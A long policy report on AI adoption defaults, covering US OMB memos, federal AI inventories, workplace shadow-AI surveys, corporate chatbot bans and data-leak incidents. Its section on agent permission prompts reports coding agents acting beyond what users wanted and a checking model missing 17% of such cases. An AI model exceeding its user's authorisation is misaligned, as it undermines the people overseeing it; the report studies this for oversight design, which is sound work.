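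A benefits agency's summary tool is a borderline case. OMB lists decisions about who gets or keeps a benefit among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. But a summary is a principal basis for the decision only if caseworkers rely on it heavily, and the agency may not know whether they do. A use can still be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

The rule for exempting a listed use changed more than the table shows. In 2024, such a use kept its safeguards unless the chief AI officer personally removed them and told OMB within 30 days. Since 2025, another official can remove them by written decision. The chief AI officer receives notice and can intervene, but the exemption stands if they do nothing. Both memos require agencies to publish a summary of each decision.

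The exemption for pilots is also new. OMB does not limit a pilot's size or length. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency must apply the safeguards where practicable. But a pilot can still affect real claims, and thalidomide reached American patients through this kind of trial use.

The 2025 memo no longer requires agencies to tell people when AI has led to an adverse decision about them. Claimants who do not know a tool exists have no reason to suspect it, so errors that only they could recognize will probably take longer to detect.

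OMB now wants officials at the lowest appropriate level to accept the risk of an AI use, and it encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the program's results. This change may improve decisions, because a backlog affects these officials more directly than it affects a central approving office. Whether they are also accountable for errors depends on the agency.

### A new default or the old one?

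In Lawfare's *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI*, Frazier (2025) argues that the 2025 memo "establishes a default of using AI" to improve government services, noting that agencies must cut bureaucratic restrictions, chief AI officers must promote adoption, and the safeguards cover only high-impact uses. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) takes the opposite view, stressing that chief AI officers, governance boards, public inventories, testing and impact assessments all survived. It describes public disclosure of waivers as new, but M-24-10 already required it, which is further evidence of continuity.

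Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two memos in detail in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and found that the definition of AI, the governance structure and the duty to stop non-compliant uses had not changed. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working at the White House, and so has an interest in its survival. The second memo is about a third shorter, which makes some cuts hard to interpret, because OMB may have made them to weaken a rule or to save space.

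Friedler and Selbst consider two changes substantive: the loss of notice and opt-out rights, and a retreat from concern about bias. The words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear, and the remaining duties refer to discrimination that is already illegal. A separate executive order has rejected the legal theory that a practice can discriminate through its effects without any intent. In Rickman's test of care records, for example, an AI model played down women's needs. In 2024 an agency using such a model would have had to look for this difference and reduce it if it was harmful. Now an agency could plausibly argue that the memo does not require it to look.

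The text of the memos supports Brookings on the formal default. Both memos let agencies proceed with ordinary uses but required checks before high-impact ones. The 2025 memo does not require agencies to use AI for any particular task. Promoting AI was not new in 2025, because in 2024 chief AI officers already had to identify and remove barriers to its responsible use.

Frazier is more persuasive about what officials now have to justify. Large agencies had 180 days to write a public strategy for removing barriers to AI. This makes someone responsible for looking for useful work that refusals prevented, which few default-deny systems do. Together with the easier exemptions, this gives an official in doubt more reasons to proceed than in 2024.

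### What the public inventories show

| Inventory | Uses reported | Uses with a rights, safety or high-impact label |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | Not comparable |
| 2024, as first published | 1,757 | 227 |
| 2024, later version | About 2,130 | 351 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 445 |

The two versions of the 2024 list give different growth rates. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105% rise from 2024 to 2025, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. Part of the growth comes from clearer reporting instructions. About 1,800 of the uses in the 2025 list were in operation or in pilots, and FedScoop reports that agencies had retired roughly 9%. The list leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

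Five agencies reported more than half of the uses. Government Executive (2026) lists the Department of Health and Human Services with 447, NASA with 425, Veterans Affairs with 367, Energy with 340 and Justice with 314. The 11 small agencies that took part reported 60 in total.

The share of uses with a high-impact or equivalent label fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025. If it had stayed the same, agencies would have labeled about 600 uses in 2025 instead of 445. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 kept an equivalent label, 32 lost theirs and eight gained one. Even if the unmatched uses followed the same pattern, these changes would explain at most about a third of the gap. The rest could be because many new uses are low-risk office tools, or because agencies read the definition more narrowly for new uses.

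For more than half of the uses that lost their label, agencies said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The 2024 definition also included that phrase, but the 2024 rules presumed a listed use was covered if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. The 2025 presumption applies only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the outcome. The nine downgraded uses at the Justice Department all support law enforcement, and the full group of 32 includes a tool for sorting threats that reach FBI field offices. A tool that determines which threat an agent reads first may matter a great deal even if it isn't the basis of any formal decision.

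Offices also interpret the definition of high-impact differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement exempted uses whose output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labeled such uses high-impact while noting that staff did not rely on the output alone. Two offices in the Justice Department gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an independent index of the list, counts 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Some of those decisions are surely right, but the inconsistencies suggest that a use's safeguards depend partly on which office classifies it.

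### What agencies did at the deadlines

Some of the required work was still unfinished two weeks after the first deadline for agencies to comply or stop using the AI. By 16 December 2024, according to *AI in Action*, a report by the CIO Council of the government's chief information officers, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses affecting rights or safety and independent evaluations for more than 70%. If those shares apply to the 227 uses then on the list, up to 45 lacked an assessment and up to 68 lacked an evaluation, though extensions may have covered many of them. The second memo replaced the first and moved the deadline for such uses to April 2026. An AI tool already running in March 2024 could therefore have operated legitimately for two years before the safeguards became compulsory.

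The news outlet FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done for the second deadline, 3 April 2026. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported a mixture of compliance, reclassification and non-response.

| Agency | What it reported or changed |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with any substandard use paused or ended; one high-impact use |
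| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to development or retired them |
| NASA | Reported guardrails for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed monitoring plans in progress and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; its other two high-impact uses showed no appeal process |
| Energy | Changed two deployed uses, both versions of Microsoft Copilot, to not high-impact |
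| Environmental Protection Agency | Changed a records system to not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use still lacked some safeguards |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no updated inventory and did not respond |

Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, which may explain some of its delay. One of its high-impact AI uses is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching.

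Brookings found that more than 85% of high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some of these uses may still have followed the rules, since agencies compiled much of the data before the deadline and an office may have tested a tool without recording it. But outsiders can only tell from these entries whether a tool has passed its checks. If nobody at OMB follows up on a blank entry, a use that should have stopped continues, and the default-deny rule for high-impact AI becomes default-permit in practice.

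Frazier expected the strength of the safeguards to depend on how often agencies granted waivers, but agencies rarely granted them. The Department of Energy had one of the few, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned, even though it had labeled the tool not high-impact. A waiver takes more effort than the other routes, since the chief AI officer must write a justification, report it to OMB, publish a summary and renew the waiver every year. Relabeling a use requires only another official's written decision, and staff can leave a field blank without doing anything. An organization that tracks only its formal exemptions could miss most of the ways staff avoid its rule.

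Few agencies seem to have stopped using a working tool because of the deadline. The named cases cover about five uses, plus an unknown number at Labor and NASA. Most tools may already have met the requirements, or stopping them may have been too disruptive. A list of when each use passed its checks would help distinguish between these explanations.

### What slows adoption

The safeguards apply to about one use in eight, so they cannot be the main obstacle to federal use of AI. Brookings found more general obstacles, drawing on the inventories, job advertisements, OMB memos, comments to the White House and 11 interviews with current and former staff at eight agencies.

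Staff with AI skills are scarce. About 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the government has advertised since the start of 2016 mentioned AI. Workforce cuts in early 2025 fell partly on recent hires, who are easier to dismiss, and so may have removed some of the specialists that agencies had just recruited. Agencies also plan their budgets about a year and a half before the money becomes available, so a product they plan to buy may be obsolete by the time they can pay for it.

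Two default-deny rules for software in general long predate the AI memos. A cloud service normally needs a security authorization called FedRAMP, and each agency must grant its systems an "authorization to operate", which the 2025 memo still requires. These rules suit software that rarely changes, but an AI supplier may replace its model several times a year. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, agencies may also wait six to nine months for permission to survey the public. This can delay both adoption and the discovery of harm, since surveying claimants is one way to find out that a tool is making mistakes.

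Interviewees also described a culture that avoids risk. Staff who had expanded a pilot successfully said it was important that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment, and White House directives under both presidents helped them justify taking risks. This supports part of Frazier's reading, because a memo can make a cautious manager willing to permit more even if it changes no formal default. But agencies also need trained reviewers, and encouragement doesn't provide them. In 2025 the average large agency reported 211 AI uses, the average midsize agency 48 and the average small agency five, so small agencies probably need shared tools and reviews more than permission.

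### How other governments set the default

Canada scores each proposed use of AI. As Friedler and Selbst explain, a department answers a questionnaire about the stakes, the context and how easily it could reverse a decision, and its answers determine which of four levels the system falls into. A senior official responsible for the program can approve the lower two levels, the head of the department must approve the third, and the Treasury Board, which resembles OMB, must approve the fourth. Departments can lower their score by describing protective measures, which makes the form easier to complete than a list of compulsory tests but allows one strength to offset an unrelated weakness.

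In December 2023 the Dutch cabinet adopted a provisional position that central government bodies should in principle not use generative AI products without a contract, such as the public ChatGPT, because these did not demonstrably comply with privacy and copyright law. They could use products under contract after a data protection assessment and an assessment of the algorithm's effects. In April 2025 the provisional position was replaced by a less restrictive one for the whole public sector, which allowed generative AI under conditions.

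In June 2023, administrators of the US House of Representatives limited staff to the paid version of ChatGPT, which they could use only for research and evaluation and without sensitive data. In March 2024, they barred Microsoft Copilot because it might send House data to cloud services that the House had not approved. In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that members and staff would get Copilot.

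Australia moved from case-by-case experiments in 2023 to general permission for low-sensitivity work, and in November 2025 its government announced a plan to give every public servant access to generative AI. All three governments first restricted tools mainly because of where the data might go. An approver can assess that risk and a contract can reduce it, but agreeing on a contract does not establish whether AI summaries are accurate.

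### The danger of adopting too slowly

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in a 2025 essay that slow adoption by government is dangerous. The essay, Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap*, says that the US government is falling behind private companies and that the gap matters more as AI improves. Officials who do not use capable AI will struggle to understand and regulate firms that do, or to respond to threats that AI makes possible, and democratic oversight will weaken relative to private power. A crisis may then force agencies to adopt AI in a hurry, without experience or tested procedures. Vaintrob therefore recommends steady adoption now, but warns that careless use could also be unsafe or give outsiders influence over government decisions.

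This argument concerns false rejection, and the harm is greater than lost hours. An approving office that refuses one tool at a time would not notice this harm, because it is spread across the whole government and would appear only in an emergency.

One objection is that an agency that builds its work around one company's model may be unable to act without it. As an example of how quickly access can become uncertain, Brookings cites the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, during a public dispute over surveillance and the use of AI in warfare. The 2025 memo encourages contracts that prevent lock-in to a supplier, but these contracts cannot stop staff from losing skills when they no longer do the work by hand.

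A second objection is that warnings about delay can lead agencies to rush. Frazier writes that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, deployed AI in sensitive settings with seemingly little oversight. Frazier thinks this could damage public trust and so slow later adoption. Vaintrob's case depends on agencies gaining experience, and they gain little from a tool whose results nobody measures.

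The federal record supports some of the concern. Reported uses of AI rose fivefold in two years, but the growth is mostly in large agencies. Since the main obstacles are staff, money and security procedures, weakening the safeguards for high-impact AI would do little to close the gap between large agencies and the rest. Agencies can gain experience fastest on low-risk work, which neither memo impedes.

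### Who can catch harm inside government

The people best placed to find a harm depend on what records they can see.

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct from inside the agency and can open its files. An inspector general could compare a sample of AI summaries with the original cases. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, which probably weakened this check.

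The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits AI use across federal agencies, but it can only recommend changes. In 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including that 15 of them complete or correct their AI inventories. Ten of the agencies agreed with the recommendations, and three others agreed in part. According to Brookings, GAO later found that guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) did not fully address privacy risks. Such audits are good at finding missing inventories and gaps in rules, but finding bias that develops slowly would require testing a tool's output.

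Courts can overturn an unlawful decision, but only after somebody sues. OMB states that the memos create no rights for the public, so a person refused a benefit cannot win simply by showing that the agency skipped its impact assessment. The claimant would first have to know that AI was involved, and would then have to rely on other law.

**Journalists and campaign groups** compare what agencies publish with what they promised. By comparing two published inventories, FedScoop noticed that the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency had changed the labels on their AI uses. The privacy group EPIC read agencies' plans for following the first memo and criticized them in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*. Outsiders can make these checks within days of publication. When an agency publishes nothing, they can report that but cannot tell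 why.

The people affected by an agency's decisions are the largest group of observers and often the first to see a factual error, such as a listed spouse who does not exist. They can still appeal under the 2025 memo, and appeals are useful evidence if someone records which ones involved an AI tool. An agency can still keep the notice that OMB no longer requires, and can add a sentence to each decision letter that names the tool and asks the reader to check the facts.

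## Surveys and usage data on workplace AI rules

Government inventories list only the AI uses that officials know about. To learn what staff do on personal accounts, researchers have to ask them or track where company data goes. Within one year, surveys of British workers put unapproved AI use at anywhere from about 10% to 71%, largely because they asked different questions.

### How many workers use AI without approval

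Deloitte UK published the largest of the British surveys in September 2026. The firm surveyed 25,000 workers between 7 May and 10 June and will repeat the survey every six months, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying* that 63% had used generative AI for work and 31% had used it without their employer's knowledge. Nearly half used free tools, and another 17% paid for at least one tool themselves, spending £958 million in total.

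Reports differ on whether the 31% is a share of all respondents or only of those who use AI. A Reuters story, relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *德勤调研：英国六分之一员工自掏腰包购买AI工具用于工作* (2026), gives it as a share of all respondents, while the headline of TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* gives it as a share of AI users. If Reuters is right, about half of the people who use AI at work have done so without telling their employer. If TechRadar is right, about one in five of all workers has.

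An employer may also not know about a use that it would permit. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten workers had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. So at least half of the unreported users had apparently not gone against their employer's wishes. Some had another reason to keep quiet, since 63% of respondents worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. Changing the rule on tools can't remove that worry.

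Wakefield Research asked more directly about forbidden use in an April 2026 survey for PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026). The respondents were 1,250 office workers outside IT in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, all at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Among those who had used AI in their work, 66% had used tools that they believed company policy did not allow. The report's title applies this figure to all office professionals.

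Another PagerDuty result casts doubt on the 66% figure. Of the rule-breakers, 48% said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning. That would mean employers had disciplined about 32% of all AI users in the sample, which seems far too high. Some respondents probably agreed with whatever the questionnaire suggested. If their answers were accurate, employers knew about much of this use.

The sponsors of these surveys often sell a remedy for the problem they measure. PagerDuty sells software for running AI agents, and its chief technology officer responded to its survey (PagerDuty, 2026) by urging executives to move staff onto "proven platforms". Microsoft, which sells Copilot, found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, according to TechRound. Okta, which sells identity security, found 52%. An Okta executive says that bans lead employees to hide their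 AI use. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) repeats this claim without evidence.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte UK, 2026 | 25,000 UK workers | Used generative AI without the employer's knowledge | 31% (base unclear) | Consulting |
| Deloitte UK, 2026 | The same | Used a tool the employer had banned or would disapprove of | Almost 10% | Consulting |
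| Microsoft, 2025 | UK employees | Used unapproved consumer AI tools | 71% | AI assistants |
| Resume Now, 2026 | 1,020 employees | Used AI tools they had found themselves | 76% | Career services |
| Okta, 2026 | Workers | Use AI tools the employer hasn't approved | 52% | Identity security |
| PagerDuty, 2026 | AI users among 1,250 office workers at large firms | Used AI tools they believed policy did not allow | 66% | Software for managing AI agents |

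Figures from sponsors with something to sell can still be accurate, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no product to sell, also calls shadow AI widespread. One of its officials told Bloomberg that organizations can't hope to block every AI tool. But a default-permit employer with no approved list would score very high on some of these survey questions. Resume Now's 76%, for example, includes people whose employer supplied no tools and didn't mind them finding their own.

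Usage logs avoid the problem of dishonest answers. Cyberhaven, which sells data security software, tracks how data moves at hundreds of companies. It found that a third of employees reached AI through personal accounts and that almost 40% of AI interactions involved sensitive data. Its customers are already worried about leaks, so they may not be typical. An employment lawyer quoted by Claims Journal points out that employers often lack evidence of AI use on personal phones, and that it can be hard to tell whether a worker was doing a task or just learning something.

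In a British survey reported by CMOtech UK, 22% of employees said they would keep using AI even if their organization banned it and might discipline them. Among senior decision-makers, the figure was 28%. People may misjudge what they would do, and some won't admit to planning misconduct, but even if the true share were double, a ban would still stop most employees.

### Why more rule-breaking under a ban does not show that bans backfire

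The best-known academic survey seems to support the critics of bans. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The University of Melbourne ran the study independently, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG partly funded it. When the results came out, KPMG's head of AI linked them to the firm's work for clients, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

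The researchers asked employees who use AI how often they had done various things at work, including uploading company information, such as financial or customer data, into a public AI tool. The headline figure of 48% combines the 34% who said they had done this at least sometimes and the 14% who said they had done it rarely. The researchers grouped this with uploading copyrighted material and breaking AI policies, and compared employees by the rule they said their employer had.

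| Employer's policy on generative AI, according to the employee | Share of employees | Share reporting these behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Bans it | 6% | 67% |
| Guides its use | 41% | 56% |
| None | 34% | 33% |
| Employee doesn't know | 19% | 38% |

Gillespie and colleagues say this suggests that bans "may be ineffective". The comparison can't show that, because it leaves out everyone who obeyed the ban by not using AI. Suppose two offices have 100 staff each. In the office with a ban, 20 people still use AI and 67% of them do something risky, or about 13 people. In the office without a policy, 60 people use AI and 33% of them do something risky, or about 20 people. The office with the ban has a higher rate of risky use among AI users but fewer risky users overall. At these rates, a ban reduces the number of risky users if it cuts the number of AI users by more than about half.

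The wording also makes bans look worse, because any use of generative AI breaks a ban, while staff at employers with no policy have almost no rules to break.

Employers may also have chosen their rule in response to how staff behaved. A firm that has just found that staff entered its source code into a chatbot is more likely to impose a ban, and banks and hospitals have more reason to prohibit AI because they handle a lot of confidential data. Either tendency would produce the same pattern even if the bans worked.

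Some 56% of staff with a guiding policy reported these behaviors, compared with only 33% of those with none. Employees with AI training also reported more complacent or inappropriate use than those without it (63% against 46%), and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. If these figures showed cause, they would count against both guidance and training. The study still recommends both and is right not to treat the correlations as causal, and the same caution should apply to bans.

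Comparing one country over time has a similar weakness. Deloitte Ireland's *Nearly two-thirds (65%) of employees use free external GenAI in work* (2026) reports that the share of workers without a policy or guidance fell from 90% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, while 65% still used free tools or paid for their own. These figures are weak evidence that rules make little difference, because such a steep fall may come from a change in the question, and many of the new policies may allow free tools.

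An employer with many offices could better measure the effect of a ban by introducing it in a random half of them, then comparing total AI traffic and the amount of sensitive data leaving each office. This would miss AI use on personal phones, so the employer would also need an anonymous survey.

### Employer encouragement in Denmark

Danish data come closer to showing the effects of employers' rules, because the researchers could link survey answers to official employment records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots can affect, including journalism, teaching and software development. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, 83% had used chatbots, compared with 47% of other workers.

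The 47% combines employers that forbade chatbots with others that allowed them or had no rule, so it can't show how much a ban reduces use. It does show that the absence of a ban isn't enough to get many people to use a tool. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, workers saw a lot of potential in ChatGPT, but employer restrictions and a perceived need for training held them back. A default-permit rule removes the restrictions but doesn't address that perceived need.

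Some of the gap between 47% and 83% must come from differences between employers that encourage AI and those that don't. A newspaper whose reporters already use chatbots has more reason to promote them than a school where few teachers do. If encouragement caused the whole gap, a benefits agency with 200 caseworkers would gain 72 users by starting to encourage chatbot use. Chatbot users in Denmark reported saving 2.8% of their working time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week, and Deloitte's British respondents reported a similar 70 minutes. At an hour each, the 72 new users would save the agency about 72 hours a week, roughly the work of two people.

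Those savings are self-reported, and it is unclear where the time goes. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Staff may have used the time to do better work, do more of it or take longer breaks. An agency that wants to know what it loses through a refusal should therefore count the claims each group of caseworkers decides. The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, and chatbots have improved greatly since then, so they probably save more time now.

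### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI responded. The block is useful to researchers because Italian programmers did not choose it and had no time to prepare for it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 GitHub users. They compared the change in users' activity in Italy with the change in Austria, France and Spain, which had no ban. The data cover the four working days before Italy's ban and the four after it, ending before Easter. They recorded whether each user did any productive work each day, such as submitting code, and measured quality by the share of suggested edits that project owners accepted.

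The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they resolved slightly fewer routine problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. The effect shrank after that. Kreitmeir and Raschky think these programmers had been losing time on faulty answers. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time.

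Their first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reached a very different result. It used a smaller sample and reported that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The same researchers have since replaced that result, which weakens it as evidence that bans destroy productivity. The reversal also shows how sensitive such short comparisons are to the choice of sample and measure.

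Beginners probably wouldn't see the same gain today, since it depended on a 2023 chatbot that was often wrong about code. The more lasting lesson is that refusing a tool can be right for some staff and harmful for others in the same week. The small loss among experienced programmers may understate the effect of a full AI ban, because GitHub's own coding assistant kept working.

Both versions found signs that some Italians got around the block, though the later one calls its evidence tentative. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), which estimated ChatGPT use from the wording of scientific preprints, found higher use in countries where ChatGPT was not legally available. But many scientists in those countries write in English as a second language, so they have more reason to use a tool that polishes text. The comparison can show that some scientists got around the restrictions, but not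 that the restrictions increased use.

A national block also differs from an employer's rule. An Italian programmer who evaded the block didn't risk losing a job, but the block applied to everyone in the country, while an employer controls only its own devices. It is unclear which difference affects evasion more.

### Clear rules

DORA, Google Cloud's software research program, studied whether staff understand their employer's position on AI. It found that AI improved individual effectiveness and organizational performance more where the position was clear and well communicated. AI also reduced friction, the obstacles that slow down a developer's work, where the position was clear, but had a neutral effect on friction where it was not.

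DORA's measure can't show whether a clear ban would work as well as clear permission, because it combines four questions: whether staff know which AI tools they may use, whether the policy applies to their work, whether the organization supports experiments, and whether staff feel expected to use AI. A company with a clear ban would score well on the first two and badly on the others, so the result could reflect encouragement as much as clarity. Google, which runs DORA, also sells AI tools to the companies that follow the advice.

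Uncertainty about the rules is common. In the Melbourne study, 56% of AI users had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. DORA suggests that some developers who are unsure hide their use and others avoid AI altogether. An employer without a clear rule can therefore have both the risks of default-permit, because some staff use AI anyway, and the lost work of default-deny, because others avoid it.

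DORA recommends sorting uses into three groups: prohibited, permitted with safeguards, and allowed. Pasting customers' personal data into a public chatbot belongs in the prohibited group, and drafting routine code belongs in the allowed group. The scheme is useful, but staff also need to know what to do with a use that fits none of the groups. A policy could cover such uses in one sentence, such as "if your use is not listed, ask before you start, and expect an answer within five working days".

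DORA warns that changing AI policy frequently can be worse than having no policy, because teams can't adapt. Several large companies changed their AI rules more than once in the first months after ChatGPT appeared.

### Companies that banned chatbots and later supplied them

In the first half of 2023, Samsung lifted its initial ban on ChatGPT and then discovered that three engineers in its semiconductor division had entered confidential material, according to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023). In May it barred staff from using generative AI on company devices and internal networks. The restriction was temporary while the company prepared a secure way to use such tools, according to a company memo reported in Bloomberg's *Samsung Bans Staff's AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023).

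Six months later Samsung announced its own AI model, Gauss, and said that employees were already using it. Gauss dealt with the problem behind the ban, since text entered into a company's own system does not have to go to an outside supplier, but it did not make public chatbots acceptable.

JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023. News reports at the time attributed this to the bank's usual controls on outside software, not to any incident. In the summer of 2024 it began giving staff LLM Suite, a portal to outside companies' models, starting with OpenAI's. CNBC's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant powered by ChatGPT maker OpenAI* (2024) reported that more than 60,000 employees had access by August. Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, told CNBC that the bank did not want its data used to train the models. The bank later said that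 200,000 people had joined within eight months.

Both companies in effect kept a default-deny rule and added a large exception for a chatbot that the company had checked and could monitor, though commentators often describe such cases as companies giving up on bans. The original bans still look reasonable as a way to prevent data leaks, because in early 2023 neither company had a contract that kept its text private.

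The weak point was that JPMorgan's staff waited about 18 months. If each of the first 60,000 users would have saved an hour a week, they lost about 260,000 hours for every month of waiting. The true loss was almost certainly smaller, because the 2023 models were worse than those used by respondents to the later surveys, and some staff would never have used them. A different rule also would not have avoided the time spent building the portal. Even so, shortening such a delay by a month would justify a good deal of extra legal and security work at a bank.

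Amazon, by contrast, at first told staff that they could use ChatGPT if they were careful with sensitive material. A company lawyer later warned them against sharing code, after Amazon reportedly saw ChatGPT responses that resembled its internal data. This kind of warning leaves use permitted by default and relies on each employee to recognize what is confidential. The Melbourne figures on uploads suggest that many employees either don't recognize confidential material or don't care.

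These three cases don't show which approach works best, because none of the companies published counts of leaks or of staff using outside tools before and after the change. The companies also had enough money to build or negotiate a private chatbot. A small charity couldn't have done so in 2023, although it can now buy a business version of a major chatbot under terms that keep the charity's data out of training.

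### Agents that ask before each action

With an AI agent, the choice of default applies to individual actions. When the user's rules neither allow nor forbid an action, the software pauses and shows a permission prompt. The user can approve the action once, approve all actions of that kind, or refuse.

A permission prompt is an unusual form of prior approval because the approver is also the person who wants the work done. When an agency's security office assesses a chatbot, the assessor has no such stake. The prompts arrive in the middle of the task, sometimes dozens in an hour, and each refusal delays the user's own work.

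In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic later reported a 3% refusal rate, which suggests a similar or higher approval rate, though the two figures may count prompts differently.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is the agent's work between one instruction and the next.

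Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step in advance and instead monitor the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. This may be sensible for a programmer, who can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but it would be less so for a caseworker whose agent sends letters to claimants, because sent letters can't be taken back.

Part of the change may come from who kept using the agent. People who found it unreliable probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the remaining users would trust it more even if no individual's trust had changed. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which offer more opportunities to interrupt. Following the same people over time would separate these explanations. Anthropic sells the agent and gains if users let it work for longer without supervision.

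Suppose a caseworker's agent asks for permission 50 times a day, and the caseworker reads ten of the requests properly and approves the other 40 unread. If one request would send a claimant's medical file to the wrong address, the caseworker has a one in five chance of reading it. The organization has a default-deny rule on paper, but four out of five dangerous actions go ahead. In one respect it is worse off than under an open default-permit rule, because the log shows that a person approved each step. An auditor looking for the cause of the leak will find an authorized action, and managers may have skipped other checks because they relied on this one.

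Asking less often can therefore make the rule stricter in practice. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that it cut prompts by 84% in internal use by confining the agent to a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the agent can reach. The agent acts without asking inside those limits and has to ask before going outside them. With an 84% cut, the caseworker would see eight requests a day instead of 50 and could read all of them. The protection then depends on where the organization sets the limits, since an agent confined to one claimant's folder can still ruin that folder.

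Another approach is to have a second AI model check each action and block the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's tests, reported with the 93% figure, the checking model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The fair comparison is with a tired person checking the same cases, which the tests did not measure.

An organization can check whether its approval prompts work by recording how long people take to answer them. If the median answer takes one second on requests that take ten seconds to read, people are not reading them. The organization can also compare refusal rates by type of action. If staff never refuse requests to read a file but refuse one in ten requests to send an email, it can stop asking about file reads and keep the prompt for emails.

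## Incident reports: who noticed the harm and how soon

Workplace surveys show how often staff upload company data or ignore a rule, but rarely whether harm followed or how anyone found out. Published incidents supply those details for a few organizations, and can show who or what noticed the harm and how long that took. They cannot show whether default-permit or default-deny leads to fewer harms, because nobody knows how many organizations follow each rule without an incident.

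### Confidential text in public chatbots

Samsung engineers leaked confidential material to ChatGPT in 2023 after the company lifted its ban on the tool. According to Fortune (2023), one employee reportedly pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get minutes. Both were ordinary office tasks, and allowing the tool did not keep confidential text out of it.

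Samsung noticed its leaks quickly. Dark Reading reported that the third came barely three weeks after the company allowed ChatGPT, and by early April Korean media were describing new restrictions. Even so, Samsung apparently could not have the leaked text deleted, since OpenAI told users at the time that it could not delete specific prompts.

The leaks came from the semiconductor division, but the May restriction that KED Global described covered the division that makes phones and appliances. It also barred staff there from entering anything about their jobs into a chatbot outside work. Samsung can't see what people type at home, so that part of the rule relied on employees' own judgment, which had failed to prevent the leaks.

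The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends US government networks, had the opposite rule and blocked ChatGPT unless it granted an exception. Officials at its parent department, Homeland Security, told Politico's Sakellariadis that Madhu Gottumukkala asked for an exception soon after arriving as acting director in May 2025. That summer he uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents were marked "For Official Use Only", according to IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*.

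The uploads set off several automated security warnings, presumably within minutes. The department then reviewed what the files might have exposed. The public learned of the uploads about six months later, when Politico published the story on 27 January 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley followed with a letter on 5 February (Grassley, 2026).

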